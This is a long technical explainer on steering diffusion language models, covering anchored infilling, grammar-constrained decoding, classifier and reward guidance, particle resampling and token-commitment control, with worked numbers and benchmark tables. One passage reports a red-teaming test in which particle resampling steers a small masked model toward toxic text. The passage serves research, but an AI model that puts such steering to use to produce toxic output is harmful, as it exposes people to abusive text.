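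If a user fixed "river" as the eighth word in the sentence about Ana's fishing, "bank" would be the most likely fifth word (probability 0.64) from the first forward pass instead of only at the last step.

A masked model needs no special preparation to generate text around fixed tokens, because it already treats visible tokens as correct. DiffusionGemma's sampler would have to restore the fixed tokens on every pass. Its network was trained on canvases where any token may be noise, so it may give the fixed tokens less weight while the surrounding tokens are still random. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag nevertheless list in-line editing and code infilling among DiffusionGemma's strengths.

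### What autoregressive models need for the same job

With an autoregressive model, fixing part of the text is easy only at the start, where the system writes the opening tokens and the model continues. If the model has already written "the deck of the" when the system forces "river" into position 8, the result is "the deck of the river". Asking for the word in the prompt helps but doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

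Rejection sampling generates complete texts and discards those that lack the required word. The texts it keeps follow the correct distribution, with "bank" in 64% of them. In this example, half of all texts end in "river", so it takes two attempts on average. If the model generated the required phrase only once in a million texts, it would take a million attempts on average.

Developers train autoregressive models to fill gaps in code by rearranging training texts so that the missing part comes last, after the passage that follows it. This is called fill-in-the-middle training. In *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested five such models on short C++ programs with random spans removed. With one span missing, the largest model, DeepSeek Coder 33B, produced valid syntax in 93.1% of cases and a working program in 69.8%.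 With three spans missing, the figures fell to 36.4% and 12.6%. They did not run diffusion models on the same gaps, so the test does not show whether diffusion does better.

### Instructions inside the output

An anchor can also be an instruction, such as a request for a counterexample at that point in the answer. *In-Place Instruction Following in Diffusion Language Models* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 5,000 tasks with anchors. Some anchors are exact phrases, some ask for a literary style in one paragraph, and some ask for a step in an argument. GPT-5 graded whether the model followed the anchor, whether the surrounding text fitted it, and whether the whole answer still did what the user asked.

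Four diffusion models scored 57.75 on average. The team tested them by adding a constant to the attention scores that determine how much other positions draw on the anchor. A moderate constant improved the answers, but a large one made them less fluent, which suggests that the models could use the anchor but gave it too little weight. The team then trained the models on examples in which the anchor was visible but excluded from the loss, and then to prefer the better of two answers. The average score rose to 73.10, and the score for exact phrases rose by 15.91 points. The sampler keeps these phrases unchanged anyway, so most of that gain presumably comes from the surrounding text.

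Fine-tuning can also limit where a model can fill gaps. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that Dream and LLaDA were fine-tuned with only the replies masked, so neither model learned to fill gaps in a prompt. Masking the whole sequence, as iLLaDA's developers also did, removes this restriction. The paper uses this ability to write prompts. A user supplies a template with gaps and a few solved examples, and the model fills in wording suited to the task.

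### A JSON template

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data as pairs of keys and values. Suppose a program needs a person's name and age. The keys are known in advance, so the sampler can start from this template:

`{"name": "▢▢", "age": ▢▢}`

Because the brackets and keys are fixed, they cannot go wrong, and the network only has to choose the values. The difficulty, according to ICLR Blogposts, is deciding how many masks to give each value. Too few cut the value short, and too many lead the model to fill the extra positions with unwanted content. Self-adaptive schema scaffolding lets the model output a null token, which leaves the remaining positions of that value empty.

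The template also doesn't stop the network from writing a word where the age should be. That takes a rule about the values.

### Why checking one token at a time fails

Enforcing a grammar on an autoregressive model is routine. At each step, a parser reads the text so far and determines which tokens the grammar allows next. The system sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and picks the next token from the rest.

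This method needs a complete text up to the current position, which a diffusion model often doesn't have. Tokens that the sampler fills in the same step can also clash, as in "New Angeles". *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number, where "1." and ".1" are both legal but independent draws can produce "..".

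### Dynamic programming over an automaton

*DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee et al., 2025) solves both problems for rules that a finite automaton can express. A finite automaton is a fixed set of states with a table that gives the next state for each state and token. Three states are enough for the end of the JSON object if the age is a whole number. In "start", a digit must come next. In "number", another digit or the closing brace may come next. In "closed", only end tokens may follow.

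Suppose the text `{"name": "Ana", "age":` is already in place and three positions are open. The network considers three endings possible: `7}` and an end token (probability 0.40), `42}` (0.35) and `45}` (0.25). Its separate predictions are then:

| Position | Predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | `4` 0.60, `7` 0.40 |
| 2 | `}` 0.40, `2` 0.35, `5` 0.25 |
| 3 | `}` 0.60, end token 0.40 |

The most probable token at each position gives `4}}`, which has one brace too many. DINGO avoids this as follows:

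1. Before generation, convert the rule into an automaton and compute where every token in the vocabulary leads from every state.
2. Go through the positions from left to right. For each state, record the probability of the most probable token string that reaches it, along with that string's last token and previous state.
3. At the last position, rule out any state from which no legal text can follow. Pick the most probable remaining state and trace the recorded tokens back to the start.

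| State | After position 1 | After position 2 | After position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| number | 0.60 (`4`) | 0.21 (`42`) | 0 |
| closed | 0 | 0.24 (`4}`) | 0.126 (`42}`) |

Two strings reach the "closed" state at position 3. Adding an end token to `4}` gives a probability of 0.24 × 0.40 = 0.096, and adding a brace to `42` gives 0.21 × 0.60 = 0.126. DINGO keeps the second and writes `{"name": "Ana", "age":42}`. A left-to-right checker that always took the most probable legal token would have written `4}`, which is valid JSON but gives an age of 4, which the network did not predict.

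DINGO's computation grows with the number of positions times the number of states, rather than with the much larger number of possible strings. If the sampler leaves a position masked, DINGO allows a transition to any state that one token could reach, so it accounts for the exact length of each gap.

DINGO finds the legal string that is most probable under the network's separate predictions for each position, which may not be the most probable legal string overall. In the example, the most likely ending was `7}`, with probability 0.40, but multiplying the separate predictions gives it only 0.064. DINGO rules out illegal combinations but doesn't correct the rest of the error from treating the positions as independent.

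Suresh and colleagues tested DINGO on LLaDA and Dream. On maths problems with variables in place of numbers, the fine-tuned LLaDA solved 19% without constraints, 27% with the left-to-right checker and 32% with DINGO. The average time rose from 23.78 to 23.92 seconds. On a JSON task, DINGO's output always matched the required format, compared with 87% for unconstrained LLaDA and 85% for unconstrained Dream. The left-to-right checker lowered Dream's figure to 30%, partly because it guarantees only a legal beginning, and the text can run out of space before it is complete. These JSON scores don't show whether the values were right.

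Dang and Ermon extended the method from finding the best legal string to drawing legal strings in proportion to their probability. They also rank positions by confidence after applying the rule, so the rule affects which tokens the sampler keeps first. On one function-calling test, where the model writes calls to other programs, Dream's accuracy was 22.4% without the rule, 61.5% with the rule alone and 69.7% with both the rule and the new ranking. On another set of function calls, processing positions one at a time more than doubled the running time. Repeatedly splitting the sequence in half and processing the halves in parallel reduced the extra time to 4%.

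Some apparent reasoning failures are formatting errors. On 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, Dang and Ermon's rule required only a grid of the right shape with the given digits intact, and did not check rows or columns. With this rule, Dream's accuracy rose from 36.4% to 92.4%.

### Context-free grammars

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot keep track of brackets nested to any depth. Programming languages and general JSON need a context-free grammar, which builds a text from rules that can contain themselves. Mündler and his co-authors check each token that the model proposes by asking whether the text, gaps included, can still become a legal one:

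1. Treat the text as fixed pieces separated by gaps, for example `int ▢ () { ▢ 2; }`.
2. Build an automaton that accepts every text containing those pieces in that order, with anything in the gaps.
3. Combine it with the language's grammar, which gives a new grammar for exactly the legal completions.
4. Search the new grammar for a single completion, such as `int main() {return 2;}`. If there is one, accept the token. If not, reject it and let the model propose another.
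5. After 100 rejections, fill the gaps with a random legal completion.

A gap can also cover only part of a word. For example, `▢2` could become the number 12 or the variable name x2, so the checker has to consider both.

Mündler and colleagues ran four diffusion models at 32 steps, generating up to 256 tokens. The method added a median of 0.1 seconds per answer. LLaDA's share of valid C++ programs rose from 13.3% to 36.1%, and to 99.7% with the random completions. But the share that worked rose only from 3.8% to 5.0%, and to 5.3% with the random completions, so most of the valid programs did not work.

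The weak point is step 2, which ignores the length of the gaps. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `for (` followed by two masks. If the model proposes `)` for the second mask, the checker accepts it because a long enough gap could hold a legal loop header. But only one mask remains between the brackets, and the header needs at least two semicolons, which are usually separate tokens.

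Their method, LAVE, takes the gap lengths into account. When the model proposes a token, LAVE fills the masks to its left ten times, using the predictions from the current forward pass, and runs an ordinary left-to-right parser on each result. It accepts the token if any of the ten can lead to a legal text. It can miss a legal completion, but in a trial with a fifth of the tokens masked, ten samples found one in over 97% of cases. After five failures in a row, LAVE returns to the last text that passed.

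With 128 steps, LAVE raised LLaDA's share of valid C++ from 74.2% to 90.9% and added 9% to the running time. The earlier method reached 86.1%. Zhang and colleagues also tested Dream on JSON with 32 steps, nearly the same test as Mündler's. LAVE raised the share of correct answers from 7.4% to 32.2%, while the earlier method raised it to 14.4%. Making LLaDA write C++ strictly from left to right, so that an autoregressive checker could be used, lowered the share with valid syntax to 66.3%, and the model often repeated itself.

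### Key order and speed in 2026

Programs usually accept JSON keys in any order. An automaton that allows this needs a separate state for every possible set of keys already written, so an object with 10 required keys needs at least 1,024 states. DINGO and the method of Dang and Ermon therefore fix the order in advance. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids the large number of states by storing the operation each token performs instead of every state it could lead to. For a closing brace, the operation checks that all required keys are present and returns to the enclosing object. During generation, the system applies the operation to the list of keys written so far. This work doesn't depend on the network's predictions, so the CPU can do much of it while the GPU runs the forward pass.

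Allowing keys in any order greatly improved accuracy. On 2,495 function-calling tasks, DConstrain with a fixed key order cut DiffusionGemma's accuracy to 37.3%, less than half its unconstrained score. With free order it reached 81.6%. LLaDA2.2, which uses blocks of 32 tokens, went from 72.7% to 81.6%. Cao and colleagues conclude that a fixed order rules out answers that the models prefer.

They also compared the methods with free order. EPIC, by Jin and Han, checks batches of proposed tokens against a grammar.

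| Method | DiffusionGemma: accuracy | DiffusionGemma: tokens per second | LLaDA2.2: accuracy | LLaDA2.2: tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 76.6% | 168 | 80.7% | 736 |
| LAVE | 79.2% | 9.5 | 79.2% | 314 |
| EPIC | 74.7% | 6.3 | 65.1% | 37 |
| DINGO, optimised | 69.9% | 3.0 | 59.3% | 42 |
| DConstrain | 81.6% | 104 | 81.6% | 387 |

DINGO's accuracy is low partly because formats it could not compile within the time and memory limits count as failures. LAVE looks far slower here than in its own paper, where LLaDA took about nine seconds to generate up to 256 tokens, so the checks made up a small part of the total time. Cao's team used much faster serving software, which makes any delay more visible. They also wrote the optimised versions of the rival methods themselves.

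Methods that only accept or reject tokens also distort the model's probabilities. Cao and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows only "aa" and "bb", and a network that gives "a" a probability of 0.9 and "b" 0.1 at both positions. The correct probability of "aa" under this rule is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. A sampler that accepts any first letter that can begin a legal text writes "aa" only 90% of the time.

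### Where the guarantees stop

With an automaton that covers the whole object, the user doesn't have to guess the length of each value, but the total length is still limited. Zhang's team found that every invalid output remaining under LAVE had reached the 256-token maximum. In most of them, the model had been repeating spaces, line breaks or other content.

Block diffusion weakens anchors as well as rules, because the model cannot use an anchor in a later block. With blocks of two words, it would still write "deck" in the fishing sentence even if the user fixed "river" at position 8. In a 2,000-token answer from DiffusionGemma, a fixed closing sentence cannot affect the first seven canvases unless the prompt also mentions it. Suresh and colleagues note that DINGO is optimal within one block but may not be across several.

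Rules can also interfere with revision. A model such as DiffusionGemma can produce a draft with mismatched brackets and repair it on a later pass. A constraint that requires every accepted token to fit a text that follows the rules prevents such drafts, and the model may have to build on a token it would otherwise have replaced.

These rules control the form of the text, not whether it is correct. Dang and Ermon's method raised the share of Dream's database queries with valid syntax from 72.2% to 100%, but the share that returned the right result rose only from 52.7% to 53.0%. A grammar also cannot express qualities such as tone, which need steering by a score.

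## Guiding generation with an external score

Steering a model towards a quality such as politeness requires a scorer, a program that reads a text and returns a number. The scorer may be a classifier, which estimates the probability that a text has some property, or a reward model, a network that gives higher numbers to better answers. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) explains that a reward model may be trained to reflect human preferences or to score the correctness of answers to mathematics and coding problems.

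The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score. It works with any language model. Each additional answer helps less than the one before, and the scorer is applied only after the model has finished writing. A diffusion model produces a full draft at every step, so the scorer can affect the text much earlier.

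### Scoring a draft instead of a prefix

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, state the goal as sampling from a tilted version of the model's distribution:

$$p_{\text{target}}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_\theta(x)\, e^{\lambda r(x)}$$

Here r(x) is the score of text x, λ sets how strongly the score counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the sentence about Ana's fishing, texts ending in "river" have a total probability of 50%. Suppose those texts score 1 and the others 0, and λ = 1.39, so that e^λ = 4. The river texts then have a total weight of 2 and the others 0.5, which raises the probability of "river" to 80%. "Deck … boat" falls from 0.35 to 0.14 but remains possible, whereas fixing the last word as "river" would rule it out.

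The score r can only be computed on a finished text. Halfway through generation, an autoregressive model has only a prefix, and the score depends on what comes next. Singhal and colleagues describe two solutions: restricting the scorer to properties that show up within a fixed number of further tokens, or training an additional network to estimate the final score from the prefix. A system could also let the model finish each prefix and score the result, but halfway through a 60-token answer, each attempt takes 30 more forward passes.

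A diffusion model predicts every open position in the pass it has to run anyway. Filling the gaps with those predictions gives a complete draft, which an ordinary scorer can read. The draft can mislead, though. At the first step of the fishing example, it reads "She fished from the deck of the river", so the scorer gives it 1, although the model is still as likely as not to write about something else. Singhal and colleagues therefore also try drawing N drafts from the same intermediate state and combining their scores:

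$$r(z_t) = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,r(x^{(j)})}\right)$$

In this formula, z_t is the partly finished sequence and x^{(j)} is the j-th draft.

In block diffusion, a draft extends only to the end of the current block, so a scorer still cannot evaluate all of a long answer in advance.

### Classifier guidance

Guidance changes the network's probabilities during sampling. Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, derive two forms of it for text and other discrete data. In classifier guidance, the sampler multiplies the model's probability for a slightly cleaner sequence z_s by a classifier's probability that the sequence has property y:

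$$p^{\gamma}(z_s \mid z_t, y) \;\propto\; p(y \mid z_s, z_t)^{\gamma}\; p_\theta(z_s \mid z_t)$$

The exponent γ sets the strength of the guidance, and γ = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Suppose the network gives "bank" a probability of 0.6 and "deck" 0.4 at one position, and a classifier for texts about rivers scores the text 0.9 with "bank" and 0.3 with "deck". At γ = 1, the products are 0.54 and 0.12, so the probability of "bank" rises to 0.82 after normalizing. At γ = 2, it rises to 0.93.

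For a whole sequence, the sampler cannot add up the products over every possible text, so Schiff and colleagues adjust each position separately, which again treats tokens as independent within a step. The classifier must still evaluate every vocabulary token at every position. On DiffusionGemma's canvas, that would take about 67 million classifier runs per step (256 positions × 262,000 tokens).

A linear approximation avoids this. Represent each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, and let z̃ be the sequence z_t with one token replaced. Then

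$$\log p(y \mid \tilde z) \;\approx\; \log p(y \mid z_t) + (\tilde z - z_t)^{\top}\, \nabla_{z_t} \log p(y \mid z_t)$$

The gradient ∇ measures how the classifier's output responds to small changes in its input. One run of the classifier and one backward pass to compute the gradient are enough to estimate how each of the 67 million replacements would change that output. Some of these estimates will be poor because swapping one word for another is not a small change. The classifier also reads the noisy sequence instead of a completed draft, so developers cannot use an ordinary classifier and have to train one on noisy text.

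### Classifier-free guidance

The second form needs no classifier. By Bayes' rule, p(y | z_s) is proportional to p(z_s | y) / p(z_s), so a model that can generate both with and without the condition y already contains the classifier's information. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$p^{\gamma}(z_s \mid z_t, y) \;\propto\; p_\theta(z_s \mid z_t, y)^{\gamma}\; p_\theta(z_s \mid z_t)^{1-\gamma}$$

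If "bank" has probability 0.6 with the condition and 0.3 without it, and "deck" has 0.4 and 0.7, then γ = 2 gives weights of 0.36/0.3 = 1.2 and 0.16/0.7 = 0.23. After normalizing, the sampler has amplified the condition's effect, raising the probability of "bank" from 60% to 84%.

Developers train one network to predict both with and without the condition by hiding the condition from some training examples. Each generation step then takes two predictions. For continuous models, *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) replaces the second prediction with a small network that reads the vectors already computed in the first. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) describes an earlier version of guidance by Nisonoff and colleagues, which combines the matrices governing how tokens change instead of the resulting probabilities. More recent work treats guidance as one of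 several operators for combining conditions, including AND, OR and NOT, though discrete models had lacked these operators, according to *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* (2026).

### Tests on DNA and molecules

Schiff and colleagues compared guided diffusion with guided autoregressive models, which few other studies have done. In one experiment, three models using classifier-free guidance generated DNA sequences of 32,768 letters for each of ten species. One classifier checked whether each sequence matched the requested species (F1, where 1 is perfect). Another tried to tell generated sequences from real ones, with a score of 0.5 if it could not and 1 if it always could.

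| Model | Species match, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | Detectability, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Masked diffusion | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Uniform diffusion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

Only the uniform model kept improving its species match as γ rose, which Schiff and colleagues attribute to its ability to edit tokens it has already written. But its sequences became much easier to tell from real DNA at γ = 3. The best compromise is probably γ = 2, where the uniform model clearly outperforms the autoregressive model on both measures. The diffusion models needed 512 steps, while the autoregressive model needed one per letter.

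The second experiment generated 1,024 small molecules, written as strings of characters, and steered them towards a property. With classifier guidance towards more rings, uniform diffusion produced 432 valid new molecules with an average of 4.84 rings. An autoregressive model steered by FUDGE, a method that applies a classifier to each candidate next token, produced 104 with an average of 4.89. On drug-likeness, a score for how much a molecule resembles known drugs, the results were close. Diffusion produced 64 new molecules and FUDGE 53, with the same average score. A ring is written as two matching marks at separate positions in the string, which may be why using the whole string helped much more with rings than with drug-likeness.

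These results may not carry over to prose, where guidance would start from a weaker model. The uniform model predicted data with small vocabularies (12 tokens for DNA and 40 for molecules) about as well as masked diffusion did. On news sentences with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, its perplexity bound was 31.28, much worse than masked diffusion's 27.04.

### Steering Sigma in embedding space

Continuous diffusion models work with vectors, so the guidance formulas for images apply to them almost unchanged. Mardani's team at Nvidia uses two guidance adjustments in its continuous models, called Sigma. Sigma refines blocks of 32 tokens and represents each token by a vector of 16 numbers. At each step it predicts the clean embedding e of every token in the block.

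The first adjustment is classifier-free guidance, with the context c (the prompt and all earlier blocks) as the condition:

$$e^{w} = e(\varnothing) + w\,\bigl[e(c) - e(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

The symbol ∅ means that the network predicts the block with no context at all, and w ≥ 1 is the strength. The second adjustment, score temperature, exaggerates the difference between the prediction and a naive guess, which is the current noisy vector z divided by its signal level α:

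$$e^{\tau} = \frac{z}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\tau}\left[e - \frac{z}{\alpha}\right], \qquad 0 < \tau \le 1$$

Take a single coordinate for which the network predicts 0.2 without context and 0.3 with it. At w = 3, guidance moves it to 0.5. If the naive guess is 0.45, a score temperature of 0.1 then moves it to 0.45 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.95. Together, the two adjustments correspond to sampling from

$$\bigl(p(\cdot \mid c)^{w}\; p(\cdot \mid \varnothing)^{1-w}\bigr)^{1/\tau}$$

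Sigma needs no special training for this. Its training texts are documents joined end to end and cut to length, so the first block often starts in the middle of a document with nothing before it, and the network learns to predict without context. A single forward pass can compute the predictions with and without context, which adds less than 5% to its running time when the system serves one request.

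Using both adjustments worked better than using either alone, and much better than using neither. They also worked better when applied to the embeddings than to the vocabulary probabilities. The best results came from w = 3 and τ = 0.1 with 256 steps per block, or about eight forward passes per output token. A distilled version of Sigma needs only eight passes per block and uses neither adjustment, so training can build much of the benefit into the weights.

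This kind of guidance makes the text follow the prompt and the earlier blocks more closely. It does not let a user add an outside scorer, and the paper does not test one.

### Following the gradient of a reward model

A reward model can also change a masked model's predictions directly. The sampler completes the current sequence, has the reward model score it, and computes how the score would change with each token. It then adds the result to the network's raw scores (logits) at each open position:

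$$\ell_i^{\text{guided}} = \ell_i^{\text{unguided}} + r_i$$

The completion passed to the reward model should consist of real tokens, but computing a gradient requires a smooth input. Averaging the embeddings of all candidate tokens gives a smooth input that may not correspond to any word, while drawing one token gives a real word but loses the information about the alternatives. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) combines the two inputs and relies more on the drawn token where the network's prediction is uncertain. Where the prediction is confident, the average is already close to a real token.

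The method is slow because every step needs a forward pass through the language model and a forward and a backward pass through the reward model. Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, tried to speed it up by filling several tokens per step and found that guidance makes those tokens incompatible more often. With guidance, the average number of incompatible pairs among tokens that a sampler would fill together rose from 1.04 to 2.47 per prompt. In one example, a guided parallel sampler wrote 5² where the calculation needed 8² and got the wrong answer.

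Their method, FastGuide, computes the reward gradient once for a group of eight positions, then fills them one at a time. It updates the language model's predictions near each new token and postpones any token whose probability has fallen below 0.5. The table shows results for Dream on RM-Bench, a set of prompts for testing reward models. Each method generated four 128-token answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. A separate 72-billion-parameter model also rated the answers from 1 to 5.

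| Method | Reward score | Separate judge | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, one token per step | 4.41 | 4.06 | 6.3 |
| Guidance, one token per step | 5.42 | 4.15 | 22.9 |
| Guidance, several tokens per step | 2.32 | 3.61 | 5.8 |
| FastGuide | 4.70 | 4.04 | 6.2 |

FastGuide took about as long as unguided best-of-4 and had a higher reward score on all three benchmarks, for both Dream and LLaDA. A separate judge model scored the two within 0.05 points of each other in all six cases, so guidance raised the reward score it was optimising more than it raised quality as the judge measured it. The full, slow version raised the judge's scores by 0.03 to 0.09 points, but it took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long as the unguided sampler. The unguided sampler could have produced 14 to 18 answers in that time instead of four, and Thaker and colleagues do not show how the best of those would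 have scored.

The strength of the reward also needs tuning. *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (2025) steers LLaDA with six reward models and picks a separate strength for each, from values between 0.01 and 32.

### Resampling several drafts

Gradients require a scorer that the system can differentiate, which rules out a test suite for code or a commercial classifier behind an interface. Singhal and colleagues avoid gradients by running several sequences side by side, which they call particles, and copying the promising ones. The method, Feynman–Kac steering, takes its name from a technique for simulating rare events:

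1. Start k particles, all fully masked.
2. Run the ordinary sampler on each for a number of steps.
3. Complete each particle into a draft and score it.
4. Compute a weight for each particle from its score.
5. Draw k particles at random in proportion to the weights. Strong particles may appear several times and weak ones may disappear.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the texts are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

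The weights, or potentials, must multiply to e^{λr(x)} over the whole run, so that the finished texts follow the tilted distribution when k is large. Many choices satisfy this. For text, Singhal's group weighted each particle by how much its score had improved since the last check:

$$G_t = \exp\bigl(\lambda\,[\,r(z_t) - r(z_{t+1})\,]\bigr)$$

The time index t decreases during generation, so z_{t+1} is the earlier, noisier state. Multiplying the factors cancels the intermediate scores, leaving only the final score and the starting score, which is the same for every particle.

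Suppose the scores of four particles have changed by +0.3, +0.1, 0 and −0.1 since the last check, and λ = 10, the value used in the text experiments. The weights are 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 0.37, so the first particle has an 83% chance of filling each of the four places. Most of the other particles disappear in this one step. If the early scores are unreliable, the method can discard a particle that would have become a good text.

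Singhal's group tested the method on 50-token continuations written by a 170-million-parameter version of MDLM, the masked model from Sahoo and colleagues. They checked and resampled 50 times per text. One test was red-teaming, in which researchers try to produce a model's bad behaviour to study it. This test used a toxicity classifier as the scorer to steer MDLM toward toxic text, which it rarely writes. Other tests used scorers for grammatical acceptability and fluency.

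| Goal | One text | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 0.3% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 23.0% | 53.4% |
| Acceptable grammar | 28.9% | 59.4% | 73.1% | 69.8% | – |
| Perplexity, scored by word-triple frequencies | 85.3 | 52.1 | 45.9 | 40.3 | – |
| Perplexity, scored by GPT-2 | 85.3 | 55.5 | 46.9 | 49.0 | – |

Lower perplexity is better, and dashes mark settings the paper does not report. Four particles always beat the best of four texts, but they beat the best of eight on only one of the three ordinary qualities, so for those qualities the method helps somewhat less than doubling N would. The gain is far larger for toxicity, the rare property. If each text has a 0.3% chance of being toxic, best-of-N would need about 250 independent texts to succeed as often as eight particles did. Fluency did not suffer, and a second toxicity classifier, not used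 for steering, still labelled 48.3% of the texts toxic.

The number of scorer calls also grows. In the toxicity test, each check scored four sampled drafts per particle, for a total of 1,600 calls with eight particles, compared with eight calls for best-of-8. This is practical with a small classifier but not with a reward model as large as the generator.

Some versions need no outside scorer. In *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the resampling weights come from the language model itself. With the same number of forward passes, the method reached a lower generative perplexity than best-of-N or ReMDM, the sampler that remasks filled positions.

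### Choosing which tokens to keep

Guidance changes what the network predicts. A masked sampler also chooses which predictions become final, a step called commitment, and normally bases this choice on confidence alone. In *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) let an external score influence the choice while leaving the predictions unchanged.

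At each step, their sampler fills every mask with the network's top token to get a draft x̃. It scores the draft, then deletes one provisional token at a time and scores each shortened text. The contribution of token i is the drop in the score S:

$$\Delta_i = S(\tilde x) - S(\tilde x \text{ without token } i)$$

The sampler rescales these contributions so that the smallest in the step becomes 0 and the largest 1, written Δ̄_i. It then ranks the open positions by a mixture of the network's confidence q_i and the contribution:

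$$\text{rank score}_i = \lambda\, q_i + (1-\lambda)\, \bar\Delta_i$$

The highest-ranked token becomes final, and the network runs again. At λ = 1 this is ordinary confidence ranking. Suppose the model is continuing a product review, the score is the probability that the review is negative, and three tokens are candidates:

| Token | Confidence | Rescaled contribution | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
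|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.80 | 0 | **0.80** | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| broke | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.74 | **0.68** | 0.62 |
| awful | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | **0.75** |

The sampler keeps "the", "broke" or "awful" depending on λ, and the model conditions every later prediction on that word. In the fishing example, choosing "river" early changed "deck" to "bank" in the same way. One weakness of the rescaling is that the largest contribution in a step always becomes 1, even if deleting that token barely changes the score.

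Aigueperse's team ran the method on LLaDA and Dream with 300 prompts in each text setting. The models either continued Amazon reviews, where the target was negative sentiment, or summarised chat conversations, where the target was the probability that the conversation implies the summary (entailment). Small frozen classifiers supplied the scores, and a separate autoregressive model measured perplexity. Every output was 60 tokens long, and the models finalised one token per step, always using the network's top prediction. Differences between columns therefore come only from the order in which tokens became final.

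| Setting | Measure | λ = 1 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, negative sentiment | score | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| | perplexity | 9.5 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| Dream, negative sentiment | score | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| | perplexity | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| LLaDA, summary entailment | score | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| | perplexity | 22.5 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 26.6 |
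| Dream, summary entailment | score | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| | perplexity | 22.4 | 23.5 | 25.0 | 27.3 |

The score rose steadily in every setting, and the text became somewhat less fluent. Classifiers not used during generation gave the same ordering. Departing from confidence ranking alone does not have this effect. When tokens were committed in random order, LLaDA's sentiment score reached only 0.41, while perplexity rose to 13.1. The same pattern appeared when the team also steered the models by editing their internal vectors, and when a version of LLaDA that takes images as input generated captions.

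The entailment result is harder to interpret than the sentiment result because a vague summary is easier to entail than a specific one. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean a better summary. Aigueperse and colleagues accept that their scores are proxies for quality and claim only that the method moves the scores in a consistent direction.

Developers can also train a policy to choose the positions. According to Aigueperse and colleagues, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train unmasking policies that balance quality against the number of steps. ReMaRL similarly trains a small network to fill, keep or remask tokens. A trained policy needs no scorer during generation, but it must be retrained for each new goal, whereas commitment control can take a new scorer at any time.

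### Choosing how many tokens to keep

The number of tokens kept per step, the commitment budget, can also depend on the score. A sampler that commits slowly while the draft is far from the target leaves more positions open to change. Aigueperse's team first measures two quantities at each step: the score of the current draft, and the average confidence of its three most confident open positions. It converts each into a percentile between 0 and 1, written ŝ and ĥ, by comparing it with values recorded at the same stage of generation on 500 other prompts. The number of tokens to keep is then

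$$u = \min\bigl(1 + \lfloor 3z \rfloor,\; 3,\; \text{masks left}\bigr), \qquad z = (1-\lambda)\,\hat s + \lambda\,\hat h$$

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. If the draft's score is at the 90th percentile, the confidence is at the 40th, and λ = 0.5, then z = 0.65 and the sampler keeps two tokens. It always keeps the tokens to which the model assigns the highest confidence.

The comparison schedule drew the number of tokens at random, with the same average number of steps. On LLaDA's negative reviews, this random schedule scored 0.37 with a perplexity of 17.1. A budget driven by the draft's score (λ = 0) reached 0.51 with a perplexity of 18.7, and one driven by confidence (λ = 1) reached 0.33 with 12.5. The mixture reached 0.39 with 15.6, slightly better than the random schedule on both measures. Across 15 settings, the adaptive budget was never worse than the random schedule on both measures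 at once, but this is a weak test because a method can pass it by trading one measure for the other. All of these texts were less fluent than those written one token per step, but they took about half as many steps.

### What the extra scoring costs

In a timed test on LLaDA, the adaptive budget added 8.5% to the running time. Ranking tokens by their contribution added 48.9%, from 1.19 to 1.77 seconds per text, although the number of denoising steps was the same. With m masks left, the sampler scores one full draft and m shortened ones, for a total of 1,890 scorer inputs for 60 tokens. The count grows roughly with the square of the length, so a 256-token canvas filled one token at a time would need about 33,000. The test used a small classifier as the scorer, and with a reward model of several billion parameters, scoring would probably take longer than generating.

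Aigueperse's team asked whether best-of-N would make better use of the same time. An extra 49% buys 1.49 texts on average, so they combined the results for one text and for the better of two in matching proportions. They compared this with commitment control at λ = 0.75:

| Setting | Commitment control: score / perplexity | Best-of-N: score / perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, negative sentiment | 0.53 / 10.5 | 0.483 / 10.92 |
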